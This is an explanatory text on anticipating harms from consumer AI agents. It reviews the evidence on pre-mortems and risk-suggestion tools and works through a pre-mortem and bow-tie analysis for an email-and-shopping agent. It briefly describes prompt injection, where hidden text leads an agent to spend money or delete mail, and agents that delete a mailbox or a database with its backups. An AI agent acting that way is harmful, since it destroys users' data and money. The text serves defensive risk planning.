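The year 2000 bug raises the same question. To save memory, many early programs stored years as two digits. On 1 January 2000, such a program might read "00" as 1900 and calculate that somebody born in 1950 was minus 50 years old. Forecasters warned of power cuts, failed banks and grounded aircraft. Governments and companies spent years correcting their software, at an estimated worldwide cost of $300 billion or more. There were few serious failures when the date came.

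The quiet New Year of 2000 didn't show whether the Y2K repairs had been necessary, since a successful repair programme and an unnecessary one would have produced the same result. Many people still concluded that the danger had been a myth. If the repairs did prevent failures, the forecasts were an example of Merton's self-defeating prediction.

Evidence from systems that nobody had repaired can help tell the two apart. The fault was real. In the mid-1990s, tills at a Michigan grocer crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. In 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield that still had the fault miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so staff wrongly told more than 150 of them that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

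But the Australian economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries such as Italy and South Korea started repairs late and spent much less, yet fared about as well as countries that spent heavily. So did many small businesses that did almost nothing. He concluded that much of the work had been unnecessary and that fixing faults as they appeared would often have been cheaper. His comparison is imperfect because the late starters used software that American firms had already corrected, and some relied less on computers. It still suggests that repairs to critical systems prevented real harm, while much of the later spending achieved little.

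A similar comparison could test fears about agents. To find out whether a confirmation step before payments prevents theft, a developer could count how many of the payments that users cancelled were fraudulent, or compare theft rates with those among users of a similar agent that has no such step. Removing the step for some users would give a clearer answer, but it would put them at risk of theft.

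### How far the cases carry over to agents

The drug figures are the best available measure of how often problems emerge after release, but the 32 per cent figure is no basis for a forecast about agents, because agents differ from drugs in several ways. A tablet sold in 2009 is the same as one sold in 2005, so reports about it accumulate. An agent may run on a new model every few months, and a warning that took 4.2 years to emerge would probably concern a version nobody still used. Most agents are also released without the clinical trials and outside review that drugs go through before sale, so late problems may be more common among agents. But many of those problems will be milder than the ones that lead to boxed warnings on drugs.

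PreventionWeb, summarising the European Environment Agency's report, says that people now take up technologies so quickly that risks can outpace society's ability to recognise and respond to them. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work reached users on every plan on its first day, which no drug or aircraft could do. But rapid adoption also produces evidence quickly. An agent that carries out 10 million tasks a week completes 300,000 in about five hours, enough to reveal many harms that occur once in 100,000 tasks. This evidence helps only if someone notices the harms. A patient who collapses usually sees a doctor, but the neighbour in the plumber case has no symptoms to alert anyone.

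Once they know about a problem, developers of hosted agents can act much faster than Boeing could. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA told pilots to use an existing emergency procedure, and the aircraft kept flying until the second crash more than four months later. Microsoft switched Tay off within a day. Switching off an agent prevents further harm but does not unsend an email or restore a deleted file. It can also harm customers who have come to depend on the service, as the Collingridge dilemma predicts.

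A remote update may not be enough if the remedy depends on another company. Apple could change the software on its own phones and trackers, but automatic alerts on Android required Google's help and took more than two years to arrive. Agents work through other companies' websites, mail services and databases, so agent developers will often face similar delays. In the PocketOS case, a confirmation request from Railway might have stopped the deletion, but neither Cursor nor Anthropic could have added one.

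The AirTag and Tay are also better comparisons for agents than drugs are, because some of their users meant to do harm, whereas no one tries to make a drug cause side effects. When stalkers, trolls or people who write hostile web pages attack a product, the rate of harm in a trial without attackers is a poor guide to the rate after release.

The 737 MAX is the more useful comparison for harm without an attacker. Boeing relied on pilots to notice a fault and respond correctly, much as an agent's developer may rely on users to refuse a dangerous request. Anthropic's testers lacked the pilots' professional training and, unlike the pilots, were not risking their lives, and 86 per cent of them let the dangerous command through.

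Boeing's experience also shows how an old assessment can stay in place after the product changes. Boeing first designed MCAS for a narrower range of speeds. In March 2016 it extended the software to slower flight, had pilots reassess the hazard in the simulator, and kept the rating of "major". Developers of agents make comparable changes far more often, for example when they connect an agent that could only read a mailbox to a bank account. Even if the model hasn't changed since testing, a hidden instruction that could once have produced only a misleading summary can now make the agent spend the user's money.

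## Experiments on pre-mortems and other aids to imagining harm

We can't know whether a pre-mortem would have changed the "major" rating in Boeing's 2016 review of MCAS. But researchers have tried pre-mortems on other plans, including a university's response to a flu epidemic, a new torpedo fuse and field challenges for army cadets. They usually measured how confident participants felt afterwards or how many problems participants listed, and seldom measured how well the plan then worked.

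### How "more reasons" became "correct reasons"

In the 1989 study that Klein cited, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington asked people to explain events, presenting some outcomes as certain and others as possible. People gave longer and more specific explanations of the certain outcomes, whether these were in the past or the future. Treating the failure as a fact therefore seems to be the useful part of a pre-mortem, and imagining oneself in the future may add little.

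As Collins points out, the study found a 30 per cent increase in the number of reasons people gave, but Klein's article reported a 30 per cent increase in identifying reasons correctly. Suppose an engineer who is asked why an agent might leak a customer's mailbox gives ten reasons, four of which are real weaknesses. A colleague who is told that the agent has leaked the mailbox gives 13. If the three extra reasons are all real weaknesses, the colleague has found seven, 75 per cent more than the engineer. If none is, the colleague has still found only four, and the team has three more false leads to investigate.

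A management textbook from Saylor Academy repeats the figure with a different mistake. It leaves out the word "correctly" but attributes the 30 per cent to imagining "what could go wrong", which is close to what people in the 1989 study did when the outcome was only possible. A manager who followed it could hold an ordinary risk review and expect the benefit of a pre-mortem.

### Confidence in the plan

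The first controlled test of the pre-mortem itself seems to have come in 2010, when Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. According to the abstract, in ISCRAM's *Book of Abstracts* from a conference on crisis management, people either critiqued the plan, listed its pros and cons, listed only its cons, did a pre-mortem, or were in a baseline group that used none of these methods. They rated their confidence in the plan several times during the study.

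Listing pros and cons, listing cons alone and doing a pre-mortem all lowered confidence more than the baseline did. The pre-mortem had the largest effect, about twice that of either list according to Collins. The comparison with cons alone is the most informative, because both groups were looking only for faults. It suggests that assuming the plan has failed lowers confidence more than just searching for faults.

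The participants then proposed solutions, and confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. Its members may have fixed the plan's worst weaknesses, or they may simply have found it reassuring to write down an answer to each problem. Nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment cannot show whether the solutions improved it. Klein was testing a method he had popularised, which makes replication by other researchers more valuable.

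*Premortem*, a later study by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott at Michigan Technological University, found a similar effect. Fifty-three students were given a message from their university's computer department, which said that after a possible security breach they had five days to change their email passwords or lose access. One group did a pre-mortem, imagining that this plan had failed completely and giving reasons. Another did a "promortem", imagining complete success, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence, rated from 0 to 100, fell more in the pre-mortem group than in the others. The effect was large by the usual standards of psychology (0.81 standard deviations), but its true size is uncertain because a typical group had fewer than 20 students.

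In a second experiment, 43 students did a pre-mortem either alone or with some group discussion, and there was no detectable difference in the effect on confidence. The printed statistics contradict each other, probably because of a misplaced decimal point, though the difference would not be significant whichever figure is correct. The result is mildly encouraging for a developer who works alone, but 43 people are too few to show that discussion makes no difference.

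At least one exercise of this kind has failed to replicate. In 2004, Lawrence Sanna and Norbert Schwarz reported that students became less overconfident about an exam, and less prone to the planning fallacy, after listing reasons they might do poorly. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues tried to repeat this in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (2018) and failed. The students considered what might happen and did not assume failure, so the result is a reason for caution about a close relative of the pre-mortem, not a failed replication of the pre-mortem itself.

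### Whether teams find the right risks

Confidence is only an indirect guide to whether people have spotted the real dangers. Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) came closest to measuring this directly, in an experiment with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. According to Collins, the researchers randomly assigned participants to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to identify risks in the same plan to upgrade a torpedo and recommend changes. The plan would replace a fuse that set off the torpedo when it hit a ship with one meant to set it off when it came close.

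A panel of senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method the team had used. A risk had to score above 70 on both to count as a "quality" risk, which ruled out far-fetched disasters and obvious faults. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more quality risks and proposed better changes to the plan.

The scenario was based on a real upgrade whose planners had missed certain risks that later mattered, which the researchers called black swans. The panel checked whether each team had found any of these risks, and the pre-mortem teams did so more often. This is the best evidence that a pre-mortem can uncover a danger that the people in charge of a project failed to imagine.

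The experiment still used only one scenario. With four to six people per team, 101 participants make 17 to 25 teams, so each method had only about ten teams, and a single team with an expert on fuses could have noticeably changed the results. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation, reports that the pre-mortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests, though not necessarily on every measure. The dissertation suggests that the method works partly by making it safe for team members to criticise one another and question assumptions. If so, it should help most in teams where criticism is otherwise unwelcome.

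Brainstorming is also a fairly weak comparison. In further experiments at Michigan Technological University, participants used either a pre-mortem or a worst-case exercise, in which they considered the worst way a plan could turn out. In one, 72 people from university organisations evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons for failure and of solutions. In another, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, and the pre-mortem produced more reasons for failure. A developer who already asks about the worst case may therefore gain less from a pre-mortem than the torpedo experiment suggests.

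In both experiments, however, the methods led people to different kinds of reasons, which may matter more than the totals. A worst-case exercise directs attention to severity, so a team using it on a booking agent might think of an emptied bank account, while a team explaining an ordinary failed launch might think of confusing permission requests. The second team could miss a tail risk such as the plumber case if everyone wrote about poor reviews and low sales, which are also ways for a product to fail.

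In the larger of these experiments, groups proposed more solutions than individuals, as expected when several people are compared with one. A fairer comparison would be between a group and the same number of people who work separately and then combine their lists. Keysor and her co-authors cite a review in which brainstorming groups produced fewer unique ideas than individuals did. In Klein's version, people write their reasons alone before sharing them, which should avoid some of that loss.

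### Whether people do better afterwards

Unlike the others, the cadets' experiment measured what happened when teams carried out their plans. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 trainee officers (52 in a later account) worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a short pre-mortem for half of the challenges and its usual method of checking a plan for the other half. With the pre-mortem, teams made better plans and significantly fewer errors, and were less likely to fixate on one approach. They took no longer overall.

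Because every team used both methods, differences in ability between the teams cannot explain the result. However, a team that had learned to imagine failure could have kept doing so in the challenges where it was meant to plan as usual, which would make the method look less effective than it is. The cadets also knew which method they were using and may have tried harder with the new one. Errors on a challenge course are frequent, visible and immediate, unlike a leak of the neighbour's messages, so the experiment is better evidence about preventing ordinary mistakes than about preventing rare ones.

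*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports much less encouraging results. It covers three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in all, about four times as many as the other pre-mortem experiments described here combined. In the first study, 937 people predicted the results of basketball play-offs. In the second, 708 made predictions about fantasy football, and in the third, 615 set themselves a health goal. In the pilot, 85 people solved anagrams. The researchers paid participants according to how well they did in all but the health study.

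After setting a prediction or goal, some participants did a pre-mortem, in which they imagined doing badly and listed at least two reasons. Others did a "preparade", in which they imagined doing well. Others imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise. Everyone could then try to improve their results, for instance by doing research or changing a prediction. As in the earlier experiments, the pre-mortem lowered confidence, especially compared with the preparade.

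But the people who imagined failure were more likely to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and less likely to mention their own skill or effort. Although they had become less sure of success, the groups did not differ in what they did to improve their results. The three main studies had roughly 200 to 300 people in each group, so a large difference in behaviour would probably have shown up.

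Gandhi and colleagues call this pattern of blame a self-serving bias. Blaming luck may be partly accurate for basketball predictions, since a fan has no influence over the play-offs. But the comparison with the preparade makes it look like bias, because luck should matter as much in a correct prediction as in a wrong one. The same habit could make a pre-mortem on a consumer agent much less useful. A team explaining the plumber case might blame the criminal who hid the text or the customer who gave the agent her bank card. Both explanations would be true, but the team would learn little from them unless it also asked why its own product had let the payment through.

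Defenders of the pre-mortem can reply that these people worked alone online, without a shared plan, colleagues or a manager who would revise the plan at the end. This reply has some merit, because a pre-mortem is supposed to change a plan, and someone predicting the winner of a play-off has hardly any plan to change. It applies less well to the health study, where people could have changed their own behaviour. Klein also co-wrote an unpublished manuscript in 2019 about what he saw as the misuse of pre-mortems on Wall Street.

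Two of Klein's examples, which Collins retells, suggest that pre-mortems can also get people to share information they had not mentioned, a benefit that none of these experiments was designed to detect. In a pre-mortem on a military project, a team member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the software would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The team solved the problem with a shortcut that its developers had been reluctant to mention. In a pre-mortem on another project, someone brought up a corporate review that nobody had mentioned during a 90-minute kickoff meeting, and the manager changed the schedule.

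In the first case, at least, the exercise got people to speak about a problem and a solution they already knew. Laboratory experiments may understate this benefit, because a student who has just read a flu plan has nothing awkward to reveal. The IBM interviews suggest that developers know of many risks that never become anyone's top priority, and a pre-mortem could bring some of these to a manager's attention. But the cases are success stories chosen by the method's main advocate, and a manager might have achieved the same by asking the quiet team member for an opinion.

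The benefit of a pre-mortem may also come more from structured discussion than from imagining failure. *Tackling upcoming projects* (Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues, 2023) tested an "event preview", in which a team answers five questions before a task, about its expectations, the result it wants, what could help, what could get in the way, and its plan of action. In an experiment with 119 teams of three, those that held a preview before a timed set of puzzles tended to do better and communicate more openly than those that did not. The experiment compared the preview with no preparation, not with a pre-mortem, so it doesn't show which is better. But teams tended to benefit from a preview even though only one of its questions is about obstacles, so a gain over doing nothing, such as the one in the password experiment, is weak evidence for imagining failure in particular.

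### Why lower confidence is not better calibration

Most of these experiments treat a fall in confidence as a success, but it is one only if people were too confident to begin with. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 90 per cent likely happen about 90 per cent of the time, and people can be underconfident as well as overconfident.

Suppose a company is about to launch ten agents, and its teams give each a 90 per cent chance of getting through its first year without a serious incident. After a pre-mortem, they lower this to 70 per cent. If seven of the ten get through the year, the pre-mortem improved the forecasts, taking their Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21 (lower is better). If nine get through, it made the forecasts worse, raising the score from 0.09 to 0.13. The teams' confidence fell by 20 points in both cases, so the fall alone doesn't show whether the forecasts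 improved.

To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what happened, or at least what was likely to happen. Nobody knows the true chance that the flu plan would have worked, or that students would have changed their passwords in time. Gandhi and colleagues chose subjects with known results, and they describe the effect as a reduction in overconfidence. But they report only people's ratings and estimates of how well they would do. These show that expectations fell, not that they became more accurate.

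A team may also become less confident without changing how it ranks the risks. If it becomes 20 points more worried about every risk, it still doesn't know whether to spend next month on hidden instructions or accidental deletions. A scale from 0 to 100 is also too coarse for rare harms. If an agent carries out 10 million tasks a week, being 99 rather than 100 per cent confident that each task will end safely means expecting 100,000 harmful tasks a week.

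Training can reduce confidence in less time than a pre-mortem meeting takes. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. But training can have the same drawback as the pre-mortem. One programme for intelligence analysts made them less confident in general but no better at recognising which of their judgments were wrong.

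Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence because they compare predictions with events. In one three-year tournament, thousands of people predicted the outcomes of hundreds of geopolitical events. From the start, their confidence roughly matched their accuracy, exceeding it by about 3 per cent. Training combined with teamwork reduced that to 1 per cent, and teamwork also made the forecasts more accurate. These forecasters got clear answers within a reasonable time, which people forecasting an agent's rarest harms will not. Even so, a developer who wants better probability estimates has more reason to practise making and checking forecasts than to hold a pre-mortem.

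### Nobody has followed the products

None of these experiments measured harm from a product after its release. The cadets' errors come closest. The torpedo experiment compared teams' ideas with a real failure but did not change what happened to any torpedo. For a pre-mortem to make a product safer, the team has to find a danger it would otherwise have missed, judge it serious enough to act on, and change the product in a way that works. The torpedo experiment supports the first step, but the results from Gandhi and colleagues are a reason to doubt that people will go on to act.

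A direct test would be hard to run. Suppose that 30 per cent of consumer agents have a serious incident in their first year, and that a pre-mortem reduces this to 20 per cent, a large effect for a single meeting. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that reduction, researchers would need about 290 agents in each group, or nearly 600 in total, while Staufer and colleagues' index of prominent agents contains 30. Rarer harms would require even more agents.

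In a smaller study, researchers could randomly assign teams within a large company to a pre-mortem or an extra hour of ordinary risk review, then count the safeguards each team added before launch. Independent testers could check whether those safeguards worked. Alternatively, researchers could follow the torpedo experiment and describe an agent as it was before a known accident, without saying what happened. For PocketOS, they would describe the coding agent, the test environment and the hosting service, then count how many teams asked what the access token could delete. Participants could not have read about the case. The experiment would also need to include agents that caused no trouble, to measure how much work the exercise creates over harms that never occur.

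### Tools that suggest harms to developers

A pre-mortem can draw only on what its participants know or can imagine. Since about 2023, researchers have built software that suggests other possible harms, usually generated by a language model or taken from a collection of past incidents.

One early tool, AHA!, took a description of a planned AI system and produced examples of how its failures might harm different groups of people. It wrote short scenarios and had both crowd workers and a language model complete them. Across five planned uses, the resulting 4,113 harms were more varied when the two sources were combined than with either alone. In interviews, nine professionals who work on responsible AI said the tool had shown them harms and affected people they would not have thought of. Some also saw a drawback, since with about 800 harms for each use, the difficulty shifts from thinking of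 harms to deciding which ones deserve attention.

Farsight, from 2024, worked inside the software that developers use to write instructions for a language model. It displayed news reports of related incidents, along with possible uses, affected people and harms, which the developer could edit. In a study, 42 people who build prototypes this way became better at identifying harms on their own after using it. This is a harder test than counting the harms people list with the tool open, because it measures whether they learned anything. BLIP, from the same year, collected undesirable consequences of digital technology from online articles. Fifteen computer science researchers who tried it listed more consequences, of more kinds, than when they relied on memory or an ordinary web search.

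These tools name other affected people, so they could prompt teams to discuss the neighbour, whereas the IBM teams tended to focus on the product. But producing more harms and more kinds of harm does not amount to better foresight, for the same reason that producing 30 per cent more reasons does not.

*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) takes a more systematic approach. It starts from five kinds of bias that can enter an AI system, such as training data that leaves out part of the population, and presents a short scenario for each. Human participants and a language model then judge which harms could plausibly follow for each affected group. The results go into a grid of affected groups against biases, so that a designer can trace a possible harm back to a decision about data, testing or use. In trials on medical diagnosis and hiring, people associated the same bias with different harms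 in the two settings.

The grid includes "passive" groups, who are affected by a system but have no part in building or running it. ECHO also collects ordinary people's views, because experts may consider too narrow a range of harms. Both features would help with consumer agents. Starting from a list of biases suits these agents less well, since unrepresentative data is not why an agent obeys hidden text. One of the five biases, deployment bias, does apply. It arises when people use a system in a setting it was not designed for, often by letting something meant to assist them act on its own. However, ECHO measures only whether people think a bias could lead to a harm, so agreement among them would not show that it could.

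RiskLens (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) is software that compares a new product with 2,034 reported incidents from the AIAAIC repository and ranks those most likely to be relevant. It compares the wording of the descriptions and eight features, including the type of technology, its field of use and its intended users. It then suggests how the new product could cause something similar, rates the likelihood, severity and urgency, and proposes safeguards. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, it retrieved an incident in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations, while a simpler system that compared only the wording returned a dispute about the images used to train an art generator.

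Tang and colleagues tested the ranking by having a language model, GPT-4o, compare 246 pairs of recommendations without being told which system had made them. It chose RiskLens's recommendation in 86 per cent of the pairs. But RiskLens had been trained on relevance ratings from GPT-4o, so the result partly shows that it had learned to match GPT-4o's judgements. A person who checked 50 pairs agreed with GPT-4o on 86 per cent of them, which is reassuring, although that person was one of the researchers.

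They also studied 21 people, mostly graduate students and researchers with some experience of AI. Each chose a product, drew a diagram of how they would assess its risks, used RiskLens and then revised the diagram. Participants rated the revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness, clarity and confidence. But the study had no comparison group. People who spend up to two hours thinking about a plan would probably prefer their second version even without the tool, and some participants may have wanted to please the researchers. Confidence also rose, although some people regard lower confidence as a sign that a pre-mortem has worked. A rise or a fall could be an improvement, depending on how much confidence the plans deserved.

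Participants' comments also led Tang and colleagues to add 13 features to the tool's comparison, such as which vulnerable groups a product might affect and what safeguards it already has. Like the other studies of these tools, however, the study did not follow developers to see whether they changed a design, so it provides no evidence about whether the tool prevents harm.

In one test of RiskLens, Tang and colleagues trained the system on products and incidents up to October 2024 and then applied it to 150 products added over the next 20 months. GPT-4o preferred RiskLens's choices about as often as before, which is useful to know because autonomous agents had risen from 1 per cent of the earlier products to 18 per cent of the later ones. But GPT-4o judged only whether an old incident seemed relevant to a new product, so the test did not check whether the product went on to cause a similar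 harm. To test whether RiskLens can foresee harm, researchers could give it descriptions of agents released before a certain date, allow it to see only earlier incidents, and compare its warnings with what those agents later did.

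## How to run a pre-mortem on a consumer agent

Software such as RiskLens can remind a team of other products' accidents, but the team still has to work out whether its own agent could cause similar ones and what to change. A pre-mortem sets aside time for this. Klein designed the exercise for projects in general, so a team working on a consumer agent must adapt it.

### Klein's steps

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a short meeting that runs as follows:

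1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone silently writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally consider impolitic to mention.
4. Each person in turn reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all.
5. Afterwards, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

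In one such session, an executive wrote that a billion-dollar environmental project had failed because interest waned when the chief executive retired. Few people would volunteer that in an ordinary planning meeting.

The silent writing matters because people often keep their doubts to themselves. At a class in 2022, Klein showed his audience the agenda and asked for comments, but nobody spoke. When he asked who had silently questioned it, people quickly raised their hands. One of them was McDermott, who had thought the order of events was odd but assumed Klein had a reason for it.

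*The Pre-Mortem*, the US National Weather Service's summary of Klein's 2003 account, has the leader look into a crystal ball that shows the disaster but not its cause. Leaving out the cause keeps the leader from suggesting an answer. If the leader of an agent team announced that prompt injection had ruined the product, most people would write about prompt injection.

Advice on length varies. McDermott says a pre-mortem can take less than 30 minutes, and NWS allows about an hour. In the McKinsey podcast *Four ways to assess projects and keep them on track*, the business professor Dan Lovallo says sessions usually last between half a day and a day. Two hours seems reasonable for an agent with access to both email and money, since the team has to consider several kinds of victim.

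### When to hold it and whom to invite

Lovallo recommends holding a pre-mortem after the company has decided to go ahead, because the exercise is meant to reduce a project's risks, not reopen the decision. People may speak more freely if they don't think their criticism will end a colleague's project. But some of an agent's harms are best handled by delaying the launch or withholding a permission, and a team can't do either if managers have already settled the launch date and the permissions. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Premortem* warns that a team facing a deadline tends to avoid hard truths.

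A good time to run the pre-mortem is after the company has decided to build the agent but before it has fixed the launch date, the default settings and what the agent may do without asking. If a safeguard could take a month to build, the session should come at least two months before the first outside user. NWS recommends rereading the pre-mortem's list every three or four months. An agent can change a lot in that time, so the team should also reread it whenever the agent gets a new model or a new permission. Boeing's MCAS shows the danger of applying an old rating to a more powerful version.

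*Pre-mortems* (2018), a post on a British government blog about digital health, describes a two-hour session a team held just before the private trial of a revised service. The organiser invited people from outside the team to find what the team had overlooked, and suggested inviting real users too, although this session had none. For an agent that shops and handles email, useful guests would include someone who answers customers' complaints, a security engineer, a user with no technical background, and someone who works for an online shop or mail service. At least one person should be assigned to speak for people who never chose to use the agent.

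Lovallo says neither the chief executive nor the project's champion should run the session. He prefers a respected person with no stake in the project. His fellow guest, McKinsey partner Tim Koller, says employees turn towards the most senior person's opinion like sunflowers. However, in a session described in McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, the project leader deliberately read first to show that the meeting was about honest disclosure. Writing before anyone speaks reduces this influence, because people have already committed themselves on paper when they hear the boss. Whoever can postpone the launch should still attend the last part, or the team may agree on changes that nobody has the power to make.

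### Failure stories for different victims

The session in *Bias Busters* concerned a data-analysis system for an aviation programme. The most important reasons for failure were slow approvals, a shortage of resources, and people's reluctance to learn a new system. Any of these could make a project fail, but none involves harm to anyone outside it.

The leader of an agent team can avoid such a narrow list by announcing several failures, one for each kind of victim, and giving people five minutes to explain each:

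- A customer has lost eleven years of email.
- A man who has never used the agent has learned that a stranger has his private messages.
- A group of small shops has blocked the agent after it placed and cancelled hundreds of orders.

Each story gives the outcome and leaves the cause open. MITRE's *Premortem Canvas* (2018), a worksheet from an American research organisation, also has people describe the failure vividly before they list causes. Its question about who is sad that the project failed helps people think of bystanders, and its question about which assumptions were wrong draws attention to safeguards that everybody trusted.

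If eight people each give three reasons for each of the three stories, the group will have 72 reasons, some of them duplicates. Reading them out at half a minute each takes 36 minutes. McDermott suggests accepting only new answers at this stage, which saves time. The note-taker can still record how many people wrote the same reason.

### Past incidents, after the writing

The leader should show the group what has gone wrong with similar products only after everyone has finished writing. People who see examples first tend to produce variations on them, a form of the Lucretius problem that Carpenter and colleagues warn about. Waiting also lets the team mark which ideas came from the participants and which from the incidents, so it can see what the silent writing added.

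For this stage, the team could use the tool from Tang and colleagues, search an incident database itself, or go through a published taxonomy of risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such taxonomies as a starting point for identifying the risks of a particular application. For each incident, the team should ask whether its own agent could do the same thing and which safeguard would stop it. In the case of Summer Yue's emptied inbox, for example, the team should ask what its agent does when it loses its instructions halfway through a task. Telling the agent to ask first would not be a good answer, because it could lose that instruction too.

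### A worked example

Suppose a company is about to release an agent that shops and manages email, and expects it to carry out 1 million tasks a week. The pre-mortem has produced a long list of possible harms, and three stand out: an unwanted purchase, a private file sent to the wrong person, and an erased mailbox. The rates and losses in the table are invented. The rates assume that the agent has the safeguards the company planned, such as asking for approval before it makes a payment or deletes many messages.

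| Harm | Invented rate | Cases a week | Invented loss per case | Loss a week | If the rate is ten times higher | If it is ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted purchase | 1 in 50,000 tasks | 20 | £40 | £800 | £8,000 | £80 |
| Private file sent to the wrong person | 1 in 200,000 tasks | 5 | £1,000 | £5,000 | £50,000 | £500 |
| Mailbox erased | 1 in 1,000,000 tasks | 1 | £3,000 | £3,000 | £30,000 | £300 |

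Unwanted purchases account for the most cases but the smallest weekly loss. Misdirected files account for the largest weekly loss, and erased mailboxes account for the fewest cases.

The ranking by loss is sensitive to errors in the estimated rates. If mailboxes disappear ten times as often as the team thinks, they become by far the largest loss, and if they disappear a tenth as often, they become the smallest. A tenfold increase in unwanted purchases would move them from last to first, and a tenfold decrease in misdirected files would move those from first to last. Before release, a team could easily be wrong by a factor of ten about something that happens once in a million tasks, so it should not ignore the mailbox just because it ranks second.

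A simpler scoring method can hide this problem. The Alliance for Decision Education suggests rating each scenario's likelihood and impact from 1 to 10 and adding the two numbers. If the team gives the purchase 7 for likelihood and 2 for impact, and the mailbox 2 for likelihood and 7 for impact, both total 9, although in the example the mailbox costs almost four times as much each week. Rough rates are usually better than scores because the team can later compare them with what happened.

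The rates should come from test records, complaints about similar products and, if possible, people who did not take part in the session. A participant who has just spent five minutes explaining how a mailbox disappeared may find it hard to believe that this would happen only once in a million tasks. Money is also an imperfect measure of harm, since the man whose messages went to a stranger might not accept that his loss was equal to 25 unwanted purchases.

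### A bow-tie for the erased mailbox

Once the team has chosen the mailbox for closer study, it can draw a bow-tie diagram, the kind the IBM developers filled in for one of their risks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes it as a fault tree, which traces the causes of an event, joined to an event tree, which traces what follows. The team writes a preventive control between each cause and the event, and a control that could limit the damage between the event and each consequence. Each row of the table below reads from cause to recovery.

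| Cause | Preventive control | Event | Consequence | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes "clear out my old newsletters" to mean all old mail | Before deleting more than 50 messages, the agent shows the number and a sample | **Mailbox erased** | The user loses receipts, tickets and letters | Deleted mail stays for 30 days in a holding folder that the agent cannot open |
| During a long task, the agent loses its instruction to ask first | The mail service refuses bulk deletions without the user's approval | **Mailbox erased** | The user does not notice until the 30 days are over | The company sends a text message at once, with a link that restores everything |
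| Hidden text in an email tells the agent to delete the rest | The agent cannot delete anything while reading mail from unknown senders | **Mailbox erased** | People who wrote to the user get no reply | After restoring the mail, the company lists recent messages that still need an answer |

The diagram makes gaps easy to see. An empty right side, for instance, would show that the team had no plan for a failed control. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods from other industries, praises the bow-tie for its attention to controls and its simplicity. It also warns that the diagram can oversimplify and often records what people already know without producing new knowledge. The bow-tie therefore works well after a pre-mortem, when the participants have already supplied the ideas.

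A team can also use the bow-tie to estimate how much another control would help. Suppose the agent tries to delete a whole mailbox in one task in 10,000, and the approval step stops 99 of every 100 attempts, which gives the assumed rate of one erased mailbox per million tasks. If the holding folder then restores the mail in 99 of every 100 cases, one task in 100 million ends in permanent loss, or about one case every two years.

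That calculation is correct only if the controls fail independently. If the agent can also empty the holding folder, one mistake can defeat both controls, just as one request at PocketOS erased both the database and its recent backups. Using a second copy of the same model to check the first is also risky, because both copies are likely to misunderstand the same requests. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists "monoculture collapse" among the ways groups of agents fail.

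A bow-tie may be too simple when the danger comes from how controls affect one another. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) contrasts it with system-theoretic process analysis, which also treats interactions between components as possible causes. That method takes longer, but it would suit an agent whose mail, payment and memory functions constantly exchange information.

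### What a limited release would reveal

The company plans to begin with 1 per cent of its traffic for four weeks, or 40,000 tasks. By the exposure arithmetic explained earlier, the chance of at least one unwanted purchase in that time is 1 − e^(−0.8), or 55 per cent. The chance is 18 per cent for a misdirected file and 4 per cent for an erased mailbox. The company can learn of these harms only if someone notices them. A customer will probably see a strange payment on her bank statement, but if people discover only one in four misdirected files, the chance of learning about one is 5 per cent.

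A month without an erased mailbox would therefore be almost no evidence that the agent is safe. Even if the true rate were ten times higher than the team assumed, there would be a 67 per cent chance that no case occurred during the trial. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case at the assumed rate, the company would need about 3 million tasks, which would take nearly six years at 1 per cent of traffic. The company should prevent this harm or make it reversible before release, and the holding folder makes it reversible.

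A targeted test can find a rare fault in far fewer trials than a random sample of traffic. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues that the chance of a hazard depends on context, and recommends recording its probability for a given input. Suppose that one task in 1,000 is a request to tidy a mailbox, and that all the one-in-a-million erasures happen during such tasks. One tidying request in 1,000 then leads to an erasure, so 3,000 trials on dummy mailboxes would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing the fault. The dummy mailboxes would need to be as large and untidy as real ones, since Yue's agent behaved well on a small one. The test would also miss causes unrelated to tidying, such as hidden text.

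The team should test the safeguards as well as the agent, for example by cutting the connection to the mail service halfway through a deletion and then trying to restore everything. Such tests seem to be rare. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7 to 8 per cent of tests covered requirements such as security, performance and resilience. The paper also says there is no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs.

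### Owners, stopping rules and dated predictions

Before the meeting ends, each risk needs an owner with the authority to switch off the function that causes it. The team in *Pre-mortems* spent half an hour working out next steps but ran out of time to assign them. It assigned them at a planning meeting the following week and had acted on a couple by the time the post was written. A team about to launch an agent might not return to the list so quickly.

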